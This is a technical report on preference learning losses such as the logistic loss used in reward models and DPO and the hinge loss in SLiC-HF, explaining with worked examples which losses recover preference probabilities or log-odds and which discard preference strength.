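# Which Preference Learning Losses Recover Preference Strength and Which Distort It

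## Preference strength and what it means for a loss to recover it

Preference learning trains a machine-learning system on comparisons. A person, or sometimes another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then raises the scores of responses like the ones picked. Developers of large language models rely on this method because people often find comparing two answers easier than writing an expert one. Developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they first fit a reward model, a network that assigns a single number to each response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers.

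Each comparison records which option won, but not by how much. The reward model still outputs real numbers, and later training treats the differences between them as amounts, so a lead of 3 points moves the language model much more than a lead of 1. The size of the difference depends partly on how often A beats B, which may be in 95 judgements out of 100 or in only 60. The rest depends on the loss function, the formula that training minimises, which turns these frequencies into distances between scores. Different losses can therefore produce different distances from identical comparisons, and so different language models.

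### Comparisons, scores and the margin

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the data as triples of a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. For a fixed prompt, s(y) is the model's score for response y, and any ordered pair of responses (y, y′) has a margin v = s(y) − s(y′). Training minimises the average of f(s(winner) − s(loser)) over the data, where f is a chosen function that falls as the margin rises from zero.

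*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that several well-known methods fit this template and differ mainly in f. Among the methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, DPO uses the logistic loss, SLiC-HF the hinge loss and IPO a squared loss. The paper treats each comparison as a yes-or-no classification problem, with the pair as the input and the winner as the label, so decades of theory about classification losses also apply here.

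Take one pair, and suppose that a randomly drawn judgement prefers y to y′ with probability η, the preference probability. With probability η the winner's margin is v. With probability 1 − η the other response wins, and the winner's margin is −v. The expected loss on the pair is therefore

η f(v) + (1 − η) f(−v).

This expression depends on the judgements only through η, so two pairs with the same η have the same best margin, regardless of the judges' reasons or how strongly they felt.

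The slope of the expected loss at v = 0 is (2η − 1) f′(0). Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0, which makes the slope negative whenever η is above one half. If f is also convex, any minimum of the expected loss then lies at a positive v, on the winner's side of zero. Every such loss therefore gets the direction of preference right for each pair, and the losses differ only in the size of the margin.

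### The Bradley–Terry model and three responses

Judging the size of a margin takes a case with known true sizes, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies one. It assumes that each response has a fixed latent score s\*(y) and that

η = σ(s\*(y) − s\*(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* call an item's latent score its "strength" or "utility". This usage is common and causes some confusion. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

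Let response A have latent score 4, B have 1 and C have 0.

| Pair | True gap | Preference probability η | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 0.953 | 20 to 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.731 | 2.7 to 1 |
| A over C | 4 | 0.982 | 55 to 1 |

The gap is far from proportional to η. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 raises η by 0.231, but widening it from 3 to 4 raises η by only 0.029. So when the probability η is close to 1, a small error in it produces a large error in the gap.

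Bradley–Terry is a strong assumption about people. It rules out cycles in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tang and colleagues do not assume it, and one can minimise a loss f whether or not it holds. This report uses it as a case with a known answer.

### Five things "strength" can mean

The claim that people strongly prefer A to B can mean any of five things, and a loss can recover one while distorting another.

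The simplest measure of preference is which response wins, that is, whether η is above or below one half. It treats pairs at 0.51 and 0.99 the same. η itself is more informative because it measures how often A beats B over repeated judgements.

The log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)), carry the same information as η on a stretched scale, with 0 at an even split and infinity at certainty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds also equal the gap between latent scores, and for A over B, where η is 0.953, both are 3. If the model does not hold, the two differ. The log-odds can be computed from η without a theory of choice, but a latent gap is defined only within a model of how choices arise, and its size depends on that model. With standard normal noise instead of logistic noise, the same η of 0.953 corresponds to a gap of about 1.67.

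The average win rate describes a single response rather than a pair. It is the probability that the response beats an opponent drawn at random from the comparison distribution μ, which describes how often each response appears in the comparisons. Voting theorists call it the Borda score. It can change greatly with μ even when nobody's opinion of the response changes. For example, response B's average win rate is 0.047 if all its opponents are A, but 0.731 if they are all C.

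Felt intensity is how much the choice matters to the person who makes it. Suppose a thousand people compare A with B and 953 pick A. They may all regard the difference as trivial, such as a better-placed comma, or they may regard B as dangerous. Either way, η is 0.953. Inferring intensity from frequency requires assuming that people choose more consistently when they care more. That seems plausible for one tired rater comparing two near-identical drafts, but much less so for a crowd that is unanimous about something minor.

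*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows a tradition in choice theory that grades preferences by frequency. If people choose A over B more often than they choose C over D, the preference for A over B is considered stronger. This is a workable definition of relative strength, but it adds no evidence about how strongly people feel.

The winner, η and the log-odds are thus all functions of η for a single pair, and so is the latent gap once a noise model is chosen. The average win rate depends on η for many pairs and on μ. Felt intensity is not a function of η. Win-or-lose labels affect the expected loss only through η, so no choice of f can recover felt intensity from them. Labels such as "much better" are one attempt to supply the missing information.

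### Proper losses

The test for whether a loss recovers η predates preference learning. It comes from weather forecasting and the theory of subjective probability, where the problem was to score forecasters so that an honest forecast earns the best expected score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster with belief Q cannot improve their expected score by announcing something other than Q, and strictly proper if any other announcement lowers it. They credit Winkler and Murphy (1968) with the term and trace the idea back to at least Good (1952).

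Their scores are rewards, and flipping the sign turns them into losses. For a yes-or-no event with true probability η, a loss is proper if reporting q = η minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other q achieves that minimum.

The Brier score dates from 1950. In its one-number form it penalises a report q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and by q² if it does not. The expected penalty is

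η(1 − q)² + (1 − η)q² = (q − η)² + η(1 − η).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when q = η. The log score gives a penalty of −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it does not. The slope of the expected penalty is (q − η)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below η and positive when it is above. The unique best report is therefore again q = η, so both scores are strictly proper.

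Some reasonable-looking penalties, such as absolute error, don't make the true probability the best report. Absolute error is 1 − q or q, depending on which way the judgement goes, and its expected value is η + (1 − 2η)q. Because this is linear in q, the best report is 0 or 1 unless η is exactly one half. For B over C, reporting the true probability, 0.731, gives an average penalty of 0.393, while reporting 1 gives 0.269. A model trained this way would assign probability 1 to a preference that more than a quarter of judgements contradict. Gneiting and Raftery find a related defect in the linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities, which favours forecasts that exaggerate the peaks of the forecaster's actual belief.

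The zero-one score, which only checks whether the outcome reported as more likely happened, is proper but not strictly proper. When η is above one half, every report above one half does equally well in expectation, so the score recovers only which option is more likely to win. In the terminology of *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022), it elicits the mode, the most likely label.

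One geometric fact explains all these proper cases. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with a general characterisation of proper scores for finitely many outcomes, and cites Savage (1971) for their role in the foundations of subjective probability. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, give Savage's theorem in the form needed for two outcomes. For a fixed report q, the expected loss is a straight line as a function of the true η. The lowest expected loss achievable at each η forms a curve. The loss is proper exactly when this curve is concave and the line for each q is tangent to it at η = q. The curve is η(1 − η) for the Brier score and the entropy for the log score. Both are strictly concave, so each line touches the curve at a single point. For the zero-one score, the curve is a tent with two straight sides, and all reports on the same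 side tie because they share one line.

Reid and Williamson also show that the slope of the expected loss for any smooth proper loss is (q − η)w(q), where the weight w measures how sharply the curve bends at q. Strictly proper losses all have the same best report and differ only in w. The Brier score's weight is constant. The log score's weight is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 5 at 0.731 and about 57 at 0.982, so it penalises a small error about A over C about eleven times as heavily as an equal error about B over C. This difference has no effect with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but a model that can't fit every pair will trade off errors between pairs differently under the two scores.

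### Links, and reading a probability back from a margin

Reward models output margins, but proper losses are defined in terms of probabilities, so a link is used to connect the two. The link of f is the function g that maps each probability η to the margin v that minimises η f(v) + (1 − η) f(−v). *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses the same definition for preference losses. Swapping the names of the two responses turns η into 1 − η and v into −v, so where the best margin is unique, g(1 − η) = −g(η) and g(½) = 0.

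For a smooth f, setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives η f′(v) = (1 − η) f′(−v). Solving for η,

η = f′(−v) / (f′(v) + f′(−v)).

This is Reid and Williamson's formula for turning a margin back into a probability. Except for losses with flat stretches, any other conversion gives inconsistent probabilities, so a formula that suits one loss gives the wrong probabilities for the margins of another. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) similarly shows, without requiring f to have derivatives, that the margins that minimize the expected loss determine the link.

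The preference probability η can be recovered from the trained margin only if the link g is invertible. Suppose g takes a different value for every η, and let a reported probability q stand for the margin g(q). The expected loss of q is η f(g(q)) + (1 − η) f(−g(q)), which by the definition of g is lowest when g(q) = g(η). Since g never repeats a value, this happens only when q = η. A margin loss with an invertible link is therefore a strictly proper loss on probabilities, expressed in terms of margins. If g were constant between, say, 0.6 and 0.9, a trained margin at that value would be compatible with every probability in that range, and no later calculation could narrow it down.

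A loss can also distort η in a way that can be reversed. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, discusses the log score with unequal weights w₁ and w₀ on the two outcomes, which makes the best report w₁η/(w₁η + w₀(1 − η)) instead of η. With weights of 2 and 1, the 0.731 for B over C becomes 0.845. The loss is not strictly proper, but in theory anyone who knows the weights can recover η exactly. Gans warns that ordinary training adds controls on complexity, such as early stopping, which pull predictions towards the middle and do not scale with the weights, so in practice the conversion is inexact.

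Statisticians and economists study the general problem as property elicitation. A property is any number that depends on a probability distribution. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, say that a loss elicits a property if, for every distribution, the property's value is the unique minimiser of the expected loss. Squared error, for example, elicits the mean. Osband showed that a property can be elicited only if, whenever two distributions have the same value of the property, every mixture of them has that value too. This is because expected loss is linear in the distribution, so a value that minimises it under both distributions also minimises it under any mixture of them.

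For a yes-or-no outcome, the condition rules out some functions of η. By a theorem of Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, as Reid and Williamson apply it, a link must be continuous and move in one direction as η rises. The log-odds qualify, but η(1 − η), which measures how divided the judges are, does not. It rises from 0.21 at η = 0.3 to 0.25 at η = 0.5, then falls back to 0.21 at η = 0.7. Functions like this can still be computed after eliciting η, which Frongillo and Kash call indirect elicitation. An invertible link therefore makes it possible to compute any function of η, including those no loss could target directly.

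A proper loss can also recover a response's average win rate, because this is the probability that the response beats a randomly chosen opponent. This works when the model outputs one number per response and the data pool comparisons against different opponents.

The expected loss must also attain its minimum. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* excludes from its definition any loss whose expected value, for some distribution, keeps falling towards a limit without reaching it. With some choices of f, this happens when one response always wins.

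A reward model gives each response one score, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. Three responses therefore have three targets g(η), but only two margins can be chosen freely. In the example, the log-odds add up, since 3 + 1 = 4. The probabilities minus one half do not, since 0.453 + 0.231 = 0.684 but the value for A over C is 0.482. When a link produces conflicting targets, the fitted scores are a compromise that depends partly on how often each pair appears in the data. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that some policy attains the best margin for every pair at once.

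Zhou and colleagues usefully separate two foundations. Savage's theory of proper losses supports fitting probabilities to choices, and a model of human choice such as Bradley–Terry supports converting those probabilities to scores. Their main theorem allows any valid pair of reward and loss functions to go with any choice model in their framework, so a developer need not believe in Bradley–Terry to use a given loss. That seems right about what is permissible, but it does not make the resulting scores mean the same thing under every choice model.

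### From scores to policies

The final stage of RLHF trains the language model, or policy, a probability distribution π over responses. The aim is a high average score without straying far from the reference policy π_ref, the model before preference training. Developers maximise

(average of s(y) for y drawn from π) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL(π, π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely produces. β sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

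This problem has an exact solution,

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. One can check it by substitution. For any policy π the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*), and KL is never negative, so the best choice is π = π\*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The awkward part is Z, a sum over every possible response, which is expensive even to estimate. But Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the difference:

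v = s(y) − s(y′) = β [log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π\*(y′)/π_ref(y′))].

DPO substitutes the right-hand side for the score difference and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every possible set of score differences corresponds to some policy, so the substitution does not limit what the method can express. Tang and colleagues show that, for any f and not only the logistic loss, the policy that fully minimises the loss is the one you would get by fitting scores with f and then maximising them under the KL penalty. A margin of v therefore means that training multiplies the reference policy's odds of y against y′ by exp(v/β).

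The equivalence applies to exact minimisers. Agarwal and colleagues object that arguments of this kind depend on unstated assumptions about how well the comparisons cover the responses the trained policy will produce. Their survey also shows that some methods, including SLiC-HF, leave the reference policy out of the margin and use plain log-probabilities. For these methods, the factor applies to the policy's own odds.

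Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, and β = 1. With the true gaps of 3 between A and B and 1 between B and C, the trained policy produces A 93.6% of the time, B 4.7% and C 1.7%. Halving every gap lowers A's share to 73.6%, but halving β as well restores the original policy exactly, so adjusting β can correct a uniform change of scale. If a loss instead changed the gaps unevenly, to 2 and 2, A's lead over C would still be 4, but B's share would rise to 11.7%, and no value of β would restore the original policy.

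## The logistic loss in reward models and DPO, which recovers log-odds

Reward-model training usually uses the logistic loss, f(v) = −log σ(v). It is close to zero when the winner leads by a wide margin, and it grows almost in proportion to the deficit when the winner trails. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) derives it from the Bradley–Terry model as the negative log-probability of the recorded choices, so minimising it is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation. The loss can also be justified without that model, because it is the log score with the reported probability written as q = σ(v), and the log score is strictly proper.

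For a pair with preference probability η, the expected loss is

−η log σ(v) − (1 − η) log σ(−v),

and its slope is σ(v) − η. The slope is negative while σ(v) is below η and positive once σ(v) is above it, so there is a single minimum, where σ(v) = η. Solving for the margin gives

v = log(η/(1 − η)).

| Preference probability η | Odds | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 0.71 |
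| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 0.98 | 49 to 1 | 3.89 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The link is therefore the log-odds, which never repeats a value, and applying σ to a trained margin gives back η. (At η = 1 the best margin is infinite.)

The dissenting judgements keep the margin finite. In the running example, η is 0.953 for A over B. When the margin is 3, each judgement for A still pushes it up by 1 − σ(3) = 0.047, and each judgement for B pushes it down by 0.953. Judgements for A are about 20 times as common, so the two effects cancel. The margins for B over C and A over C settle at 1 and 4 for the same reason, so the fit recovers the true gaps however often each pair appears in the data.

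DPO applies the same loss to the margin built from the policy itself. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, the loss on one comparison is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

The expression inside σ equals the log-odds when the loss is at its minimum, so training multiplies the reference policy's odds of y against y′ by (η/(1 − η))^(1/β). For A against B, this factor is 20 when β = 1 and about 400 when β = 0.5. The loss recovers the log-odds for any β, but β changes how far the policy moves from the reference. When β = 1 and the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the trained policy produces them in the same proportions in which judges chose them.

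### When there is no reward to recover

The example recovered the true gaps because it assumed that they exist. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the recorded comparisons instead and ask when a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce them. Their condition is that each response y has a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y against y′ equal h(y)/h(y′) for every pair in the data. Equivalently, each pair's log-odds must be the difference between the two responses' fixed scores.

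One way to satisfy the condition is to draw the winner and loser independently, given the prompt. If winners come from a distribution p₊ and losers from p₋, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, with score log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). A developer gets such data by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's and always labelling the strong model's answer the winner. The score then measures how much likelier the strong model is than the weak one to write a given response, and it doesn't depend on any judge's opinion. So a good Bradley–Terry fit is not by itself evidence that the scores measure anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues also note that producing the winner by editing the loser is likely to break the condition.

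Their main theorem covers the case where the condition fails. Up to constants, the logistic loss equals the average, over pairs weighted by how often judges compare them, of

η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)), with q = σ(v).

This is the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the fitted one. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities (a KL projection), where "closest" depends on which pairs the data contain.

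Projecting pairwise log-odds onto score differences can erase preference strength entirely. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, and compare the three pairs equally often. The log-odds for each pair are 0.85, but the three score gaps around the cycle must sum to zero. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each score to zero shows that, at the minimum, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Here every response wins half its comparisons, so the fitted scores are all equal, and DPO would leave the reference policy unchanged. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the judges are indifferent, even though they have a clear preference in every pair.

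If judges compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, and their opinions stay the same, the fitted gap between A and B rises to 0.71, with C halfway between them. The model then ranks A above C, although C beats A 70% of the time. If judges had compared B with C most often instead, the model would have ranked B first.

The logistic fit can get an order wrong even when the preferences contain no cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, studied the Elo rating used in chess, which is the same logistic fit applied to players. They describe three players with a clear order that the fit gets wrong. For instance, suppose P beats both Q and R 55% of the time, and Q beats R 95% of the time. P is the best player in the sense that P beats each of the others more often than not. But if every pair plays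 equally often, Q wins more games than P, and the fit places Q 0.44 above P. It therefore predicts that Q wins 61% of their games, when Q actually wins 45%. Every loss with a downward slope at zero gets the direction right for a pair taken alone, but that guarantee can fail when the same scores have to fit several pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result on synthetic data. They started with preference probabilities that fit a Bradley–Terry model, then disturbed them so that no such model fit but the closest one stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores, measured against that closest model, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 on the undisturbed data. More data brought the scores closer to the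 projection, as the theorem predicts, but left a large error in the probabilities that further data would not remove.

### Gaussian noise

The logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about people. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), each response has a true utility, the annotator adds a personal bias to each, and the annotator picks whichever response then looks better. The result is Bradley–Terry if the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, and Thurstone's 1927 model if it follows a normal distribution. In Thurstone's model, η = Φ(gap/scale), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

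Suppose the running example's true gaps are still 3, 1 and 4, but the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation as the logistic noise, about 1.81. The preference probabilities become 0.951, 0.709 and 0.986. The derivation of the best margin for a single pair still holds, because it doesn't depend on where η comes from. The targets are the log-odds, 2.96, 0.89 and 4.28, and σ maps each one back to the right probability. Anyone who knows the noise is Gaussian can apply the inverse of Φ to these probabilities and recover 3, 1 and 4.

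A reward model with one score per response can't reach all three targets, because 2.96 and 0.89 add up to 3.85, not 4.28. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted gaps are about 3.07, 0.91 and 3.98. The fitted probabilities are then off by at most half a percentage point, which is too small to detect in most datasets. The error grows with the gap, because under Gaussian noise the log-odds rise roughly with the square of the true gap when that gap is large. A true gap of 8 would require a margin of about 12.

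The mismatch was worse in the reinforcement-learning experiments of *Sign-SZPO* (2025), where preference probabilities rose linearly with the true gap but the standard methods assumed a logistic curve. Performance dropped significantly for most of the methods tested, including an online version of DPO and a reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

Instead of assuming a curve, Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, estimates the function from score gaps to preference probabilities together with the policy. The data can still determine the relative sizes of the gaps when there are three or more responses, because the gap between the first and third must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. Suppose two sets of scores both explain the data, and let m be the function that converts one set's gaps into the other's. Then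 m must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions that do so are multiplications by a constant. So if the data contain enough different combinations of gaps, they determine the scores up to a shift and a scale. The shift has no effect on the policy, and Kallus fixes the scale by setting in advance how far the policy may move from the reference.

Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough for generating several answers and keeping the best, but not for training under a KL penalty, where the policy depends on exp(s/β) and two reward models with the same ranking can produce quite different policies.

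### The price of log-odds

Raising η from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the margin, about the same as the 0.71 added by raising it from 0.50 to 0.67. Both changes roughly double the odds, and under the logistic loss each doubling of the odds adds the same amount to the margin.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object to this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They show that, when the Bradley–Terry model holds, both RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of beating a randomly drawn opponent, subject to the KL penalty. This objective rewards a tiny improvement on a nearly settled pair as much as a large improvement on a pair that divides people. That looks wrong if the aim is for more people to get the answer they prefer, since the tiny improvement wins over 1 judgement in 100 and the large one wins over 17.

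The reply is that log-odds are right if the latent score is the quantity wanted. Under Bradley–Terry, the latent gap between responses that win 99% and 98% of the time against the same opponent is about as large as the gap between responses that win 67% and 50%. The probabilities bunch up near 1 only because noise seldom overturns a large gap. The disagreement is therefore about what training should maximise, which can't be settled by examining the loss. However, the reply depends on the logistic curve. With standard Gaussian noise, going from 0.98 to 0.99 corresponds to a latent gain of 0.27 and going from 0.50 to 0.67 to a gain of 0.44, so the two are no longer equal even for someone who cares only about latent scores.

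Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also give an example with four responses. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time, while the fourth beats every other response 75% of the time. In their run with β = 0.1, DPO favoured the first response, which they attribute to the 99% win rate. The loss alone doesn't explain this result. If every pair is compared equally often, the logistic fit ranks responses by the sum of their win rates, which is 2.25 for the fourth and 1.49 for the first, so the exact minimiser ranks the fourth highest for every β. Uneven sampling or incomplete training might explain the result, which is weak evidence against log-odds themselves.

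The statistical cost seems to me harder to dismiss than the objection about aims.

Strong preferences are harder to estimate precisely because the log-odds scale stretches differences near certainty. With n judgements on a pair, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 1/√(nη(1 − η)). For 100 judgements this is 0.20 at an even split and 0.71 at η = 0.98, so the stronger preference needs about 13 times as many judgements for equal precision. If raters accidentally flip 2% of labels, even a unanimous preference appears as 0.98, and the labels can't support a margin above 3.89.

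### How much data the scores need

Reward models are rarely trained on 100 judgements of the same pair. Sun and colleagues contrast them with public chatbot rankings, which have 1.7 million comparisons among 130 systems. In reward modelling, a typical response appears in only one comparison, so the network has to estimate its score from judgements on similar responses.

Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors that affect how well this works. The first is the size of the true gaps. A learned gap can have the wrong sign only if its error is at least as large as the true gap, so it takes a larger error to misorder widely spaced responses. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs constrain the scores of the test responses. For any two candidate scoring functions, one can divide their average squared disagreement on the compared pairs by their disagreement on the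 test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. A value near zero means that two reward models could agree on nearly all the training data and still differ widely on the test responses.

For three responses A, B and C, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, connectivity is 3. If 98% of the comparisons are between A and B and 1% go to each of the other pairs, connectivity falls to 0.09 because few comparisons link C to A or B. If nobody compares C with A or B, connectivity is zero and C's score is arbitrary.

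The two quantities combine in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of response pairs that the learned scores put in the right order. When the model class contains the true scores, then with high probability, for every k > 0,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D · C/(k² · connectivity),

where D is a constant and C shrinks as data accumulate and grows with the flexibility of the model class. C also contains the cost of log-odds. It is divided by the curvature of the loss at the largest gap the model class allows, which is 0.25 for gaps near zero but only 0.018 for gaps of 4. Large gaps are thus easier to rank and harder to measure.

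In synthetic tests with 16 items, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order raised accuracy substantially when data were scarce, but the advantage shrank as data grew. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. The paper also reports results for reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. All were tested on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback, relabelled by a separate reward model.

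| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite smaller margins, which fits the theory. But there are only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outscored HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data.

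### When DPO and two-stage training coincide

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the Bradley–Terry model is false, provided the logistic loss has a minimiser. In the 70% cycle, for example, both methods return the reference policy.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference policy does not favour the dispreferred response too strongly. Suppose people prefer A to B with a true reward gap of 3, β = 1, and the reference policy produces B 100 times as often as A. Training multiplies A's odds by about 20, so the policy still produces B about five times as often as A. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure of DPO's derivation. But two-stage RLHF ends at the same odds, as they acknowledge when they call its result the optimal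 trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Their condition is useful for telling when the optimal policy favours the response people prefer, but the two methods have the same exact optimum whether or not it holds.

Their remedy adds a margin by which the winner's score must exceed the loser's before the loss becomes small. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from DPO's 28.9% to 32.6%. The margin also means that the score difference no longer equals the log-odds. With an extra margin of 1, B's score would settle 1.65 above C's instead of 1.

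The methods differ more seriously when the policy can't represent every distribution over responses, and no real language model can. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then projects the true reward onto the rewards that the available policies can express, again weighted by how often each pair appears. Their example has three responses with rewards 3, 2 and 1 and a policy with one adjustable parameter, θ. Raising θ makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely. The reference policy produces all three equally often, so its average reward is 2.

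If nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst, DPO raises θ to match their log-odds, which lowers the probability of the best response. With β = 10, the average reward falls to 1.97. Two-stage training with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead and reach 2.02. The judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited, so the error comes entirely from the restriction on the policy. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the DPO loss to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and report better agreement with held-out human preferences than plain DPO.

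Two-stage training avoids this only if its reward model is flexible enough to fit the true scores. Otherwise, the reward model introduces its own projection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, therefore concludes that the better choice depends on how expressive the models are, how much data there is and how badly the assumptions fail.

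## The hinge loss in SLiC-HF, which recovers only the winner

The hinge loss, f(v) = max(0, 1 − v), falls in a straight line until the winner leads by 1 and is zero from there on. Statisticians know it from the support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate two groups of examples by the widest gap. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used it to train language models on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts.

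### The full objective

For a prompt with winner y₊ and loser y₋, SLiC-HF minimises

max(0, δ − log π(y₊) + log π(y₋)) − λ log π(y_t).

The first term reaches zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by δ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so this happens when the model is about 2.7 times as likely to write the winner as the loser. The second term, cross-entropy with weight λ, keeps the model close to good writing by raising the probability of a target text y_t. The target is either the human-written summary or the best of the model's own samples, and the two worked about equally well. This term serves the same purpose as the KL penalty but doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

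The pairs can come directly from human comparisons. In the version that worked better, the model generates eight summaries, and a separate ranking model trained on the human comparisons picks winners in a knockout tournament. The ranking model outputs only "A" or "B", so this version discards preference strength before computing the hinge loss. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of a larger RLHF model 66% of the time, though the preferred model's summaries were also slightly longer.

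Tang and colleagues use a simplified hinge in their family of losses. They drop the cross-entropy term and apply max(0, 1 − v) to DPO's margin, which is measured against the reference policy. Every pair therefore starts at a margin of zero, and reaching 1 means multiplying the reference policy's odds of the winner over the loser by exp(1/β), about 22,000 when β = 0.1. In SLiC-HF, by contrast, a pair has zero hinge loss from the start if the model already favours the winner by enough. Because the total probability of a text tends to fall with its length, a short winner may clear the threshold before training begins, while a long one starts far below it.

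### The best margin

For one pair with preference probability η, the expected hinge loss is

η · max(0, 1 − v) + (1 − η) · max(0, 1 + v).

Between −1 and 1 both terms are active, and the sum is 1 + (1 − 2η)v, a straight line. It slopes downward if η is above one half, so the loss keeps falling until v = 1. Beyond that point only the dissenting judgements contribute, and the loss rises with slope 1 − η. The best margin is therefore 1 for every η strictly between one half and 1. By symmetry it is −1 when η is below one half, and at exactly one half every margin from −1 to 1 is equally good. (At η = 1 the loss is zero for every margin of 1 or more.)

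Under the hinge loss, a pair that splits judges 51 to 49 gets the same margin as one that splits them 99 to 1. Under the logistic loss, the two margins would be 0.04 and 4.60. Changing δ changes both hinge margins together, so it can't make them differ.

The jump at one half also makes the result unstable for close pairs. If the true η is 0.51 and 100 people judge the pair, the less popular response gets more votes about 38% of the time. The fitted margin is then −1 instead of 1, whereas the logistic margin would usually move by a few tenths.

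### Why recalibration fails

A common way to get probabilities from support vector machine scores is to fit a curve from scores to observed frequencies. At the hinge's minimum, this cannot recover preference strength. In the running example, A over B and B over C have preference probabilities of 0.953 and 0.731, but both have a best margin of 1, so any function of the margin gives them the same number. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting curve would assign both 0.842, the average of their true probabilities.

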